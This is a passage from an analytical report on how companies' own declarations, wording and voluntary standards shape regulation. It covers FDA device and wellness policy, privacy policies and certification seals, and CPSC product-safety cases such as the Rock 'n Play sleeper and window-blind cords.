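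Suppose Larkfield needs the FDA's permission to sell its prescribing assistant. If Larkfield declares the software "compares the prescribed dose with the drug's maximum", it may find an older dose-checking program to use as a predicate. If it declares the software "selects chemotherapy doses for children", it may find no predicate and have to run a clinical study in children.

The narrow declaration is cheaper because Larkfield would not have to pay for the study. Some doctors might still use the software for children's chemotherapy, since FDA generally regulates what manufacturers promote, not how doctors practice. Larkfield could earn some revenue from that wider use, but it could not advertise it, and its 510(k) clearance would not protect it from liability if a child were hurt.

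FDA does not have to accept a company's own description of a device's intended use. Its regulations define intended use as the "objective intent" of the people responsible for the label, which FDA can infer from their statements, the product's design and how they distribute it. Colorado's new AI law takes a similar approach.

### Decision-support software

Some descriptions take a product out of device regulation altogether. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded five kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, and FDA lists each of them by what the software is "intended for". One kind is software that supports clinical decisions. It has to meet four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) set out between them. In outline, the software must:

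- not be intended to analyze medical images or signals
- be intended to display or analyze medical information
- be intended to support health professionals or give them recommendations
- be intended to let those professionals review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software

Larkfield's dose checker might qualify if it showed doctors the maximum dose and the source of the figure. The same program would not qualify if Larkfield sold it to patients, because the third and fourth criteria cover only software for professionals. The fourth criterion also depends more on what Larkfield intends than on what doctors do, so the software could still meet it even if a hurried doctor accepted every recommendation without looking at the source.

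The FDA's interpretation of the third criterion may have changed how companies designed their products. To meet the criterion under the agency's 2022 guidance, software had to offer several recommendations, such as a list of treatments. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics said this forced developers to build "artificial choice" into tools even when clinical guidelines pointed to one best option. If the critics were right, developers made their products worse to fit a legal definition. But the firm is only reporting their complaint, and it doesn't say how many products were affected.

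FDA relaxed this position on January 6, 2026. It no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that FDA did not define "clinically appropriate". If Larkfield's assistant recommended one antibiotic, Larkfield would be the first to judge whether any other was appropriate, and it would have a financial reason to decide that none was.

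This leniency is less secure than the statutory exclusion because FDA can change its enforcement policy. FDA issued the new guidance without asking for public comments. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls that unusual for changes of this size. FDA then replaced the guidance on January 29 with another version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

### The wording of wellness claims

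The clearest example of a legal rule that rewards particular words is FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), its guidance on products that promote a healthy lifestyle. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against these products if they are low-risk and the company intends them only for general wellness. The guidance includes many sample claims, some of which differ by only a few words:

| Subject | Fits the wellness policy | Does not fit |
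|---|---|---|
| Weight | Assists with weight-loss goals | Treats obesity |
| Anxiety | Tracks sleep, work and exercise, which may help with "living well with anxiety" | Helps treat an anxiety disorder |
| Muscles | Increases muscle size | Treats muscle atrophy |

If a company mentions a chronic disease, FDA asks whether it has "specifically expressed" the connection as "may help to reduce the risk of" or "may help living well with" the disease. A company that wrote "reduces the risk of diabetes" would fail this test, but would pass if it changed the wording to "may help to reduce the risk of diabetes". The cautious wording is often more accurate too, because exercise doesn't prevent every case of diabetes.

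Wording affects a product's legal status even within the policy. According to a table in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, wellness software that makes no reference to disease isn't legally a device, while FDA merely chooses not to enforce the rules for software that connects a healthy lifestyle with a chronic disease.

In one respect, the policy rewards companies for telling users less. When readings fall outside the normal range for wellness, a wellness product may tell users that seeing a health professional could help. But the notification must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or give a clinical threshold. Someone with dangerously high blood pressure might therefore receive a vaguer warning from a wellness product than from a regulated monitor. FDA has a reason to restrict these notifications, because a diagnosis from a device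 it has never reviewed could be wrong.

Careful wording cannot qualify every product. FDA gives the example of a wearable glucose sensor whose maker warns people with diabetes not to use it and markets it as a way to learn about food. The claim counts as general wellness, but the product doesn't qualify because its tiny needles pierce the skin. FDA also looks beyond the label to advertising, the user interface and what the product does. A company that called its sensor "medical grade" in an advertisement would lose the benefit of a careful label.

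### WHOOP's blood-pressure feature

In 2025, the fitness company WHOOP tested the limits of this policy with a feature that gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. WHOOP told FDA that the feature was for wellness and not for diagnosing disease. FDA rejected this argument that July in a warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025).

FDA reasoned that measuring blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the company writes. It cited the feature's green, yellow and orange gauge and the WHOOP website's promise of "medical-grade health & performance insights". FDA concluded that WHOOP's disclaimers did not outweigh the design, and it had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. The agency added that blood-pressure estimates were not low-risk, because a falsely low reading could delay treatment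 and lead to a stroke.

In September 2025, FDA announced that its wellness policy did not cover blood-pressure devices, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA’s 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices*. The agency reversed itself four months later in new guidance, which includes the example of a wrist-worn product that reports blood pressure, sleep and pulse. The product qualifies if the company has validated its blood-pressure values and makes no claim that implies medical use.

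FDA closed the case in June 2026 with a second letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026). The letter cited the new guidance and WHOOP's changes to both the product and its labeling, but it did not describe those changes, so the outcome doesn't show that new wording alone would have been enough. WHOOP's disclaimers had failed in 2025, when FDA was willing to examine the design.

The legal effect of a self-declared purpose also depends on the regulator's policy. Such a purpose gave WHOOP little protection under the old policy, but under the new one it helps determine whether FDA reviews a blood-pressure product before people use it. A falsely low reading is equally dangerous under either version of the guidance, although the requirement to validate the values should make such readings rarer.

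### Marketing and clearance documents

If companies described their products modestly to FDA and ambitiously to customers, their clearance documents and marketing would differ. Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023) looked for one such difference in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*. Among the devices that FDA cleared between November 2021 and March 2022, they found 119 with substantial software and a public summary, and compared each summary with the company's website.

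For 96 of the devices, the two were consistent. Another 15 were "discrepant": the website used AI-related language, but the clearance summary did not mention AI and FDA did not list the device as using it. The remaining eight were "contentious", because the website only hinted at AI with words such as "smart".

Of the 96 consistent devices, 52 did not mention AI in either place. The 15 discrepant devices make up about a quarter of the 59 whose websites openly used AI-related language. One was the NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system that measures blood flow in the brain. Its maker advertised "cutting-edge AI", while the public summary mentioned an algorithm but did not discuss AI.

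This is weak evidence of strategic drafting. Clark and colleagues counted the word "algorithm" on a website as AI-related language, although plenty of ordinary software uses algorithms. A company might have left AI out of its summary to attract fewer questions, or its marketing staff might have exaggerated. Clark and colleagues did not investigate the reasons, but they suggest that FDA's outdated guidance and the lack of a uniform application format may have contributed. They compared claims about technology, not medical use, so they did not test whether companies promoted devices for purposes that FDA had not cleared.

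### Plans for updating AI devices

FDA also lets a manufacturer write its own rules, which the agency reviews before they take effect. An AI device may need frequent updates, and a new application for each one would be slow, so the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again.

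A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes and how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Manufacturers can use a plan with premarket approval, 510(k) clearance or the De Novo route, but some modifications still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

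Suppose Larkfield's assistant is a regulated device, and FDA authorizes this plan: "Every three months, we may retrain the software on new prescriptions. We will release the new version only if it catches at least 99% of overdoses in 1,000 test cases." Under the plan, Larkfield can immediately release a version that catches 99.2%, but not one that catches 97%. Larkfield has to apply again before the software can start choosing chemotherapy doses, because the plan covers only retraining.

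This arrangement gives Larkfield a reason to write a broad and precise plan, because a narrow plan would save it fewer applications and a vague one would give FDA little to evaluate. Larkfield would still prefer an easier test, such as catching 90% of overdoses, so the plan's strictness depends on whether FDA insists on a harder one.

FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024 and revised it in August 2025, so there has been little time to learn how demanding the authorized plans are. An authorized plan mainly lets a manufacturer release updates faster. If Larkfield's software had 510(k) clearance, a patient could still sue over an update that followed the plan exactly.

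## Privacy policies and self-certification: measurements of wording and compliance

The FDA can refuse to authorize a device maker's plan, but no American regulator approves an ordinary privacy policy before a company publishes it. The government can still punish a company for breaking its own policy. Because so many companies publish privacy policies, researchers have been able to measure how vague the policies are and how often companies follow them.

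### How American law treats a privacy promise

In the mid-1990s, US policymakers had to decide whether to regulate what online companies did with personal data or leave it to the market. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2021) describes their compromise, in which companies would disclose their practices, mostly voluntarily, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would police the disclosures for accuracy. Because breaking a policy counted as deceiving customers, a company faced much less risk if it promised little and kept its promises.

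Congress required privacy disclosures in health care and finance and on websites aimed at children under 13. California has required commercial websites to post a privacy policy since 2004, and its requirement quickly became the practical standard for the whole country. The European Union went further and specified what companies must disclose.

The basic American arrangement for privacy policies resembles California's SB 53 more than a safe harbor. But a company can find out what data it collects, whereas an AI developer often can't measure the risks its safety framework covers, so vague wording has fewer innocent explanations in a privacy policy than in a safety framework.

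### Measuring vague wording

Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation*, developed a way to score how vague one policy is relative to another by looking for words that leave open whether, when or how much a company does something. An invented example is "We may generally share some of your information with partners as necessary." Here "may" leaves open whether the sharing happens at all, "generally" allows unstated exceptions, "some" leaves the amount unspecified, and "as necessary" makes the sharing depend on an unclear condition.

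"Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation" uses software to rate policies from several online industries, and compares the ratings with two benchmarks to test whether government-mandated notices are less ambiguous than notices that companies write freely. The comparison can show which notices are clearer, but not that fear of liability made the others vague, because a mandate also changes what a notice has to contain.

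Vague privacy policies may hurt companies. In a companion paper, *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception*, Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues (2016) had people rank vague terms from 15 policies by comparing them in pairs. In surveys that varied the wording of a scenario, people were less willing to share personal information when the wording was vaguer. But survey participants had the wording in front of them, and few customers read privacy policies.

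A privacy policy's most frequent readers may be the company's own managers, who have to decide whether it permits a new use of data. Public Citizen's *What to do about privacy policies?* presents the legal scholar Christopher Bradley's argument that a policy constrains these managers only if it is clear enough to bind the company even when read in the company's favor. "We may share some information" would fail this test because, read that way, it permits almost any kind of sharing.

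The largest source on trends over time is a collection of 1,071,488 English-language policies from more than 130,000 websites, which Amos and colleagues assembled from the Internet Archive. The median policy grew from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019. The median reading level rose from grade 11.9 in 2000 to grade 13.2, roughly the first year of college, in 2019. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) also found that policies became less readable between 1996 and 2021, particularly around the times when new privacy rules arrived.

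Reading level is a poor measure of vagueness, though. "We use your data as we see fit" is easy to read and commits the company to nothing. Particular phrases are better evidence. The share of policies containing "may collect" varied by 22 percentage points between its lowest and highest values, and the share containing "may include" varied by 24 points. Amos and colleagues suggest that policies may be growing more ambiguous but leave the question to later research. Their caution is sensible, because a longer policy is more likely to contain any given phrase. A company that added "we may collect your location" to a policy that had never mentioned location would also tell its users more than before.

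Policies also omit information. Only 25.8% of policies in 2019 mentioned web beacons, which are tiny, usually invisible images that let the site's owner or an advertiser record a visit. Another research team had found them on 94.6% of the 10,000 most popular websites. The two figures cover different sets of websites, and a fifth of the websites linked to at least one further policy that might have explained the technology. The gap is still large enough to suggest that many policies are incomplete as well as vague.

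Rules about content can make policies more specific. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, policies that used its vocabulary grew by an average of 136 lines in half a year, compared with 15 lines for other policies. Amos and colleagues also cite a comparison by Linden and others of policies from 2016 and 2019, which found that the later ones covered more subjects and were generally more specific.

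### Protected wording for American banks

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act required financial institutions to send customers a privacy notice by July 2001 and every year afterward. Regulators let each bank design its own notice but published sample clauses. Most of the agencies made these clauses a true safe harbor by guaranteeing that a bank using them properly would satisfy the rule. Eight federal agencies later reviewed the results in the Federal Register's *Final Model Privacy Form Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act* (2009). They reported that institutions had made "extensive use" of the clauses, but they did not count how many institutions used them.

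Customers struggled with the notices. Hochhauser (2001) analyzed 60 of them in *Lost in the Fine Print* and found that they required the reading ability of a third- or fourth-year college student. Regulators themselves had written a vague sample clause that referred to disclosures "as permitted by law", which a bank could use with little risk of making a false statement. When state insurance regulators showed similar wording to three focus groups, people in all three asked what the law permitted and what would happen if it changed.

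Banks also added their own wording. The agencies found notices that opened with assurances about how much the bank valued privacy, which drew attention away from the sharing disclosed further down. Some banks wrote "We do not sell your information to third parties" where the agencies thought it might mislead people. In *An Evaluation of the Effect of US Financial Privacy Legislation*, Sheng and Cranor (2006) examined the policies of 50 financial companies from 1999 to 2005. They concluded that large banks and credit card companies complied minimally and used the law's exceptions to share data without offering customers a choice.

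In 2008, the agencies paid for a test with about 1,000 shoppers in five malls. Each shopper saw notices from invented banks. Mars Bank shared little information, Mercury Bank shared more and Neptune Bank shared the most. The notices came in four formats, including one made only of the sample clauses and a new one built around a table.

The sample clauses did well on simple tasks, such as finding out how to opt out of sharing, because the notice was short. They did worse when people had to give good reasons for choosing a bank. People who read them generally preferred less sharing, but were more likely to pick a bank that shared more because it offered an opt-out. They apparently didn't realize that Mars Bank offered no opt-out because it shared so little. The table did best overall, but most people still had only a limited understanding of what the banks did.

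The agencies ended the protection for sample clauses after December 31, 2010 and gave it to a standard two-page form, as Congress had told them to do in 2006. Many companies objected that they would lose their legal protection or that the form was too simple for their practices. But an informal poll of small banks found that many were likely to use it, and some small institutions said it would help them show customers how little information they shared.

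The new safe harbor leaves much less room for strategic drafting. A bank qualifies only if it keeps the form's wording and order and adds nothing beyond a few permitted items. The safe harbor doesn't cover the facts the bank fills in, so using the right form doesn't protect a bank that wrongly answers "no" to a question about sharing.

A clear notice can still mislead people if the company's other documents differ from it. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (Xian, Tran and colleagues, 2025) studied how banks now combine the form with separate policies for their websites and apps. The 2,073 banks in its sample held 97% of all federally insured bank assets. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, the study found frequent mismatches between the form and the other disclosures about sharing data for marketing. Some mismatches may be innocent, because a website policy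 can cover visitors who have no account, but a customer who reads only the form may still get the wrong impression.

### False claims of conformance

A false claim of conformance differs from vague wording because the standard is clear enough to check and the company doesn't meet it. *Self-Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2016) examined 249 policies and found that 27% claimed to comply with a specific outside guideline. These policies were generally inconsistent with the guideline's requirements.

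The EU–US Safe Harbor, which operated from 2000 to 2015, relied on claims of this kind. European law restricted transfers of personal data to countries with weaker protection, but an American company could receive the data if it declared to the US Department of Commerce that it followed seven privacy principles. The department listed companies on the basis of this self-certification.

Connolly (2008), in *The US Safe Harbor*, checked the whole list for the consultancy Galexia. The list had 1,597 entries in October 2008. Galexia removed duplicates, companies that collected no European data, and entries the department had marked as out of date, which left 1,242. After further checks, only 348 met the most basic requirements of the last principle, enforcement.

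Hundreds of the 1,597 entries were duplicates or had openly lapsed, so the result is less damning than "only 348 out of 1,597" suggests. But Galexia did not test the other six principles, and it doubted that many of the 348 would pass, since some of their privacy policies were only two sentences long. The study also found companies making false claims about the program.

Only 54 of the 348 companies that did pass applied their membership to all categories of data, and Galexia noted that a company's public policy might not mention that its membership was limited. A company that handled only one kind of European data would have a good reason to certify narrowly, but a customer who saw the words "Safe Harbor" could easily assume that the certification covered all data.

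Researchers can check compliance more directly in children's apps by watching what the software does. In *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018) tested 5,855 free Android apps whose developers had agreed to obey the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in return for a place in a family section of Google's app store. They ran each app for ten minutes on a modified phone that tapped the screen at random and recorded any data the app sent. An app that sent a child's location during the test had not obtained a parent's verifiable consent, because random taps cannot provide it.

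About 57% of the apps appeared to violate COPPA, though some may not have, because the law has exemptions that the software couldn't assess. The test could also miss violations, since random tapping doesn't reach every part of an app.

Reyes and colleagues suspected that many developers had not meant to break the law. Developers often build apps from other companies' components, such as advertising software, and misunderstand what data those components collect. A false claim of conformance is therefore weak evidence that the developer drafted it strategically.

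### Weak companies that seek certification

Certification can mislead customers through adverse selection, even if nobody lies. A company with a bad reputation has more to gain from a seal of approval than one people already trust, so if the seal is easy to get, untrustworthy companies may be overrepresented among its holders.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested for adverse selection using data on about half a million popular websites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, whose automated systems signed up for emails and installed programs to find out which sites sent junk mail or spyware. Edelman disclosed being a member of SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

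| Seal | Sites with the seal | Trustworthy, with the seal | Trustworthy, without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 99.0% | 97.5% |

Edelman found that sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. A seal informs customers only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones. In his data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. The difference remained when he accounted for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or email sign-ups.

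TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' self-assessments, while BBBOnLine required membership in a local Better Business Bureau and a satisfactory record of handling complaints. These requirements may explain why BBBOnLine's members did better, although only three of the 287 failed and the advantage was not statistically significant. Stricter review also limited the program's size. BBBOnLine reported issuing only 631 privacy seals and later closed the program to new applicants.

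TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of these findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant first had to change its policy, website or practices. Both claims could be true even if TRUSTe's members were worse than average, because they might have been even worse before certification. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

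A site with a TRUSTe seal could treat its users badly without breaking TRUSTe's rules or its own privacy policy. TRUSTe didn't limit how many emails a site could send, and one certified site, which offered "free" gifts, generated 485 messages a week to a single test address. The site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses with other companies.

COPPA has an official safe harbor in which certification brings a legal benefit. A company that passes review by an FTC-approved organization is less directly exposed to FTC enforcement. Reyes and colleagues found 237 certified apps and compared them with their full set:

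| Behavior during the test | Certified apps | All tested apps |
|---|---|---|
| Sent GPS coordinates | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Sent an email address | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Sent the name or address of the Wi-Fi hotspot | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Sent identifiers to services that ban use in children's apps | 32.9% | 18.8% |
| Sent location or contact details without consent | 10.1% | 4.8% |

Certified apps were no better on most measures and worse on some, though they seem to have been somewhat more likely to encrypt the data they sent. The sample is imperfect because most certifiers did not publish member lists, so Reyes and colleagues had to search online for seals and mentions of certification. The 10.1% also represents only 24 apps. Developers in the comparison group had also promised to obey COPPA, though nobody checked, so the figures show how little certification added to that promise.

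Adverse selection could explain these results, but so could careless certifiers who improved nobody's behavior. One of the 66 apps certified by the Children's Advertising Review Unit leaked location or contact details, compared with 10 of the 24 certified by TRUSTe. But that difference might also reflect the kinds of apps each certifier attracted.

The FTC has since acted against certifiers as well as app makers. In 2014, it alleged that TRUSTe had failed more than 1,000 times to do the annual rechecks it promised, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. In 2021, the FTC removed Aristotle International from its list of approved COPPA programs. These cases support Haykel's concern that private certifiers of AI developers would be lax with the companies that pay them.

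### Why the trends do not prove that liability caused the wording

The FTC's power to punish broken promises can't by itself explain why companies increasingly wrote "may collect" in their privacy policies, because the FTC had that power throughout the period in which the phrase spread. Vague statements are harder to sue over, and companies may have come to fear enforcement more. They may also have collected more kinds of data or copied one another's policies, and either could have made "may" more common.

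Comparisons between industries have a similar weakness. Banks hold different data and serve different customers than online shops, and the standard bank form is clearer partly because the government tested its wording on consumers. A low vagueness score for banks would be evidence in favor of that form, but it would be little evidence of how a bank would write with the same liability but no form.

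The GDPR simultaneously required particular disclosures, gave people new rights over their data and allowed serious penalties. The required disclosures could have lengthened privacy policies even if the penalties had no effect.

A better test would follow companies that publish separate policies for Europe and the United States but handle data the same way in both. If their European policies became vaguer after 2018 on subjects where the GDPR left the wording open, and their American ones did not, the larger penalties would be a likely cause. Researchers could study the changes in wording using the collection of dated policies that Amos and colleagues have published, but they would need separate records of what each company did with the data.

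## Product-safety standards written by manufacturers

Manufacturers of cribs, window blinds and thousands of other American consumer products write safety standards together, in committees that often include testing laboratories, consumer groups and government staff. The standards are voluntary, but they carry legal weight because a good enough one can stop the government from imposing its own.

### How a voluntary standard can block a mandatory one

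The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees most household products. Congress changed the law in 1981 to make CPSC prefer voluntary standards to mandatory ones, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. Under the U.S. Code's *Consumer product safety standards*, CPSC "shall rely upon" a voluntary standard if following it would adequately reduce the risk and companies are likely to comply substantially.

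The procedure favors manufacturers that act early. When CPSC gives advance notice that it may regulate a product, it has to invite anyone to submit an existing standard or a plan to write one. If the industry then approves an adequate standard, CPSC must end its rulemaking, even if that standard has not yet taken effect. The U.S. Code has required since 1990 that the standard already exist, so a plan is not enough. To override a standard that companies have adopted, CPSC has to find that it would not adequately reduce the risk or that too few companies would comply. It must also find that its own rule is the least burdensome one that would work.

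Suppose the surface of a popular heater reaches 90°C, and CPSC is considering a limit of 70°C. If the manufacturers approve a standard that allows 90°C, they don't have to redesign anything, and CPSC has to show that 90°C leaves too many people with burns. CPSC could easily dismiss a limit of 200°C. The manufacturers therefore do best with the weakest standard that CPSC would accept or would struggle to prove inadequate. How weak that standard can be depends on the accident data.

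This arrangement protects manufacturers from regulation but not from lawsuits. Hurwitz and Lu found that complying with a standard almost never settles the case. Fear of lawsuits is one reason companies follow voluntary standards, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Another is that retailers ask for proof of compliance. Industry participants generally believe that compliance is high, but nobody routinely tracks it.

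Voluntary standards matter even more for cribs and other durable baby products, because the industry's text becomes the starting point for the mandatory standards. Under a 2008 law, CPSC must make those standards substantially the same as the voluntary ones, unless it concludes that stricter requirements would further reduce the risk of injury.

### The Rock 'n Play

In October 2009, Mattel's subsidiary Fisher-Price began selling the Rock 'n Play Sleeper, a free-standing bassinet that held a baby on its back at a 30-degree angle. The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021). The report argues for stronger Consumer Product Safety Commission powers, but it draws on thousands of internal documents from five manufacturers.

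Fisher-Price marketed the product for overnight sleep, although pediatricians recommended a firm crib mattress. Between August 2008 and February 2009, its internal safety committee warned three times that the company needed to research the baby's position. The company never completed research showing that the product's angle was safe. It tested the product at home with 62 babies and consulted one doctor, who was not a pediatrician. This broke no rule because the federal bassinet standard set no maximum angle.

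In 2010, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) proposed a maximum incline of five degrees, which would have taken Fisher-Price's inclined sleeper, the Rock 'n Play, off the market. Fisher-Price wrote to the agency that the limit would "inadvertently prohibit" products that did not present the risks the rule was meant to address. CPSC then excluded inclined sleepers from the rule and told the company that they belonged under a different standard, written by ASTM International, a private standards body.

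Mike Steinwachs, a Fisher-Price engineer, led the ASTM committee that wrote the standard. ASTM limits manufacturers to half of a committee, but it doesn't count consultants and testing laboratories that depend on them for business as manufacturers. ASTM published the standard in May 2015, more than five years after the Rock 'n Play's launch. It set a maximum angle of 30 degrees, the same as the Rock 'n Play's.

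The match suggests, but doesn't prove, that Fisher-Price dictated the limit. CPSC officials told the House investigators that ASTM had no written rationale for it. They recalled that early discussions had started from a 45-degree limit for car seats and subtracted a safety margin. Fisher-Price employees had justified the product's angle in much the same way, although car seats are not meant for overnight sleep.

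Regulators abroad were stricter. In 2011, Health Canada told Fisher-Price to market the product as a "Soother" instead of a "Sleeper". The company tested both names on 327 expectant mothers and found significantly more interest in buying a "Sleeper", so the more cautious statement of intended use would have reduced sales. Fisher-Price therefore stopped selling the product in Canada and kept the name elsewhere.

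Fisher-Price learned of the first death in December 2012. Two months later, the pediatrician Roy Benaroch wrote to the company that the product was unsafe for routine sleep. Fisher-Price replied that the product "complies with all applicable standards". ASTM did not publish its standard for inclined sleepers until two years later.

### The company's defense and the ban

In a February 2018 report to CPSC, Fisher-Price counted 14 deaths involving the Rock 'n Play, pointed to extra bedding and babies rolling over, and said it knew of nothing showing that the product had caused or contributed to any of them. That April, its consultants argued that babies were less likely to die in a Rock 'n Play than in a crib or bassinet. CPSC rejected the comparison, partly because it relied on crib sales, which leave out the many cribs that families hand down or sell secondhand.

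Kitty Pilarz, the company's head of product safety, also told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform that researchers study what is dangerous and rarely publish proof that something is safe. She said the company had relied on research into angles that had caused problems, such as car seat angles, and on its experience with children's products.

However, CPSC showed that the research was possible when it paid $248,000 for a study by Erin Mannen, a biomechanics researcher, and a team of doctors and engineers. By comparison, Fisher-Price sold $35 million worth of the sleepers worldwide in 2017. In September 2019, Mannen's team concluded that none of the inclined products it evaluated was safe for infant sleep. Babies who rolled face down had to work their muscles harder than on a flat surface, so they would tire sooner and could suffocate.

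Fisher-Price had recalled all 4.7 million sleepers that April. Federal law generally prevents CPSC from naming a manufacturer without first giving it a chance to object, so the agency's 2018 safety alert about inclined sleepers did not mention the Rock 'n Play. Then CPSC accidentally sent *Consumer Reports* data that included product names, and the magazine linked the Rock 'n Play to at least 29 deaths. Fisher-Price offered a recall within days of hearing from the magazine. The House investigators put the final toll at more than 50 babies, though a death in the sleeper doesn't by itself prove that the angle was the cause.

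The standard also affected other companies. Dorel, which sold its own inclined sleepers, told the investigators that it had consulted no doctor or scientist about their safety because it relied on ASTM's expertise. Dorel knew of no deaths in its products, but it recalled them in July 2019. An inadequate standard can therefore do more harm than one company's inadequate document, because competitors may treat the standard as proof that someone else has checked the design's safety.

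CPSC decided in June 2021 to ban inclined sleepers, and Congress passed its own ban in May 2022. The U.S. Code's *Banning of inclined sleepers for infants* covers any product with a surface steeper than ten degrees that a company intends, markets or designs for a baby's sleep. Renaming a sleeper a "soother" would not exempt it. Manufacturers had 180 days to comply, which matched the November 2022 date CPSC had planned for its rule, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2022).

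### Window cords

Children can strangle in the cords that raise and lower window blinds. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (2022) counts 194 reported strangulations and near misses among children aged eight and under from 2009 to 2020, 89 of them fatal. The Window Covering Manufacturers Association (WCMA) has published a voluntary standard since 1996 and gradually made it stricter:

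| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Separate pull cords, or a release device where several cords share a tassel; devices to hold continuous loops taut |
| 2002 | Stops on the cords inside the blind |
| 2012 | More durable safety devices; more warnings |
| 2018 | Ready-made ("stock") products must have no operating cord, an inaccessible one, or one no longer than 8 inches |
| 2022 | No free-hanging operating cords on made-to-order ("custom") products |

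CPSC staff had asked for much of this in letters in 2001 and 2002, which urged WCMA to eliminate free-hanging cords long enough to circle a baby's neck. They raised the issue again in 2012, and in 2014 they asked WCMA to reopen the standard. CPSC formally began work on a mandatory rule in January 2015, and in August 2016 WCMA committed to removing dangerous cords, with exceptions.

The 2018 standard made ready-made blinds safe, but it was narrow because it exempted custom products, whose cords posed the same danger. A customer who ordered an unusual size could still choose a long cord. The Window Covering Manufacturers Association (2022) said that stock products made up about 80% of the market, but CPSC estimated that custom products accounted for 44% of units sold. Custom products also tend to cost more, so manufacturers had more revenue at stake.

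According to Kids In Danger's *CPSC Cuts Cords*, WCMA said it would start work on another standard for custom cords within six months of the end of 2018, but it missed the deadline. CPSC proposed its own rule for custom products in January 2022 and adopted it that November. WCMA's stricter version, also from 2022, took effect in June 2024. It requires the vast majority of products to be cordless or to have short or inaccessible cords, according to the Window Covering Safety Council's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Revised Window Covering Safety Standard*.

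The Window Covering Manufacturers Association sued over the Consumer Product Safety Commission's (CPSC) rule on custom window coverings, and a federal appeals court struck it down in September 2023. The court accepted CPSC's analysis of the 2018 voluntary standard, according to Product Safety Letter's *Court Vacates CPSC Rule on Custom Window Coverings over Process* (2023). But it found that CPSC had not disclosed some of its accident data and had set an unjustified deadline. So a regulator may fail to replace a voluntary standard even if it can show that the standard is inadequate.

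It is unclear how many injuries the 2018 standard prevented. The Window Covering Manufacturers Association's *U.S. Court of Appeals Vacates Consumer Product Safety Commission Rule* said that incidents had steadily declined since the standard took effect. CPSC's figures show 48 incidents in 2009, between 8 and 17 a year from 2011 to 2018, 11 in 2019 and 8 in 2020. Most of the decline came before the standard. However, CPSC warns against comparing individual years because reporting is incomplete, and many homes still have older blinds.

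### Why one standard became stricter

The clearest difference between the two cases is the threat of regulation. CPSC removed that threat for inclined sleepers when it excluded them from the five-degree rule. For window cords, it began a rulemaking that only an adequate voluntary standard could stop. CPSC's duty to rely on industry standards can therefore push manufacturers toward stricter ones, as in Van Koten and Ortmann's experiment. The timing supports this explanation, but Canada also introduced a rule in 2022 against hazardous cords on all window coverings. That gave companies selling in both countries another reason to change.

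The accident data also differed, because the cause is usually obvious when a child strangles in a cord but can be unclear when a baby dies asleep. The baby's death may be due to the product, loose bedding, an illness or sudden infant death syndrome. The last of these was the official cause of the first death reported to Fisher-Price. That uncertainty made the 30-degree limit harder to challenge.

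Consumer groups may have helped, since they took part in the window-cord process and petitioned CPSC for a ban. But they had also taken part in 2010 and 2012, when the industry mostly added warnings and better safety devices. ASTM's process was also open to consumer advocates and doctors, although it did not require a doctor's approval.

Cost may matter as much as any of these factors. Manufacturers could already make almost every kind of blind without cords, and they conceded first on the cheaper stock products. Fisher-Price had no alternative like this, because the incline was its product's main selling point.

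Two cases cannot show which difference mattered most. They also can't show how often manufacturers write weak standards, because Congress investigates a standard after children have died, not when it works. A committee's standard also differs from a company's own specification, since Fisher-Price needed other committee members to accept 30 degrees.

### When meeting a government standard protects a company in court

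Some states give manufacturers a legal presumption in their favor if their products meet government standards. Under a Texas law in force since 2003, courts presume that a manufacturer is not liable if its product's design complies with the mandatory federal standards that govern the risk at issue. An injured person can defeat the presumption by showing that those standards were inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information to the government.

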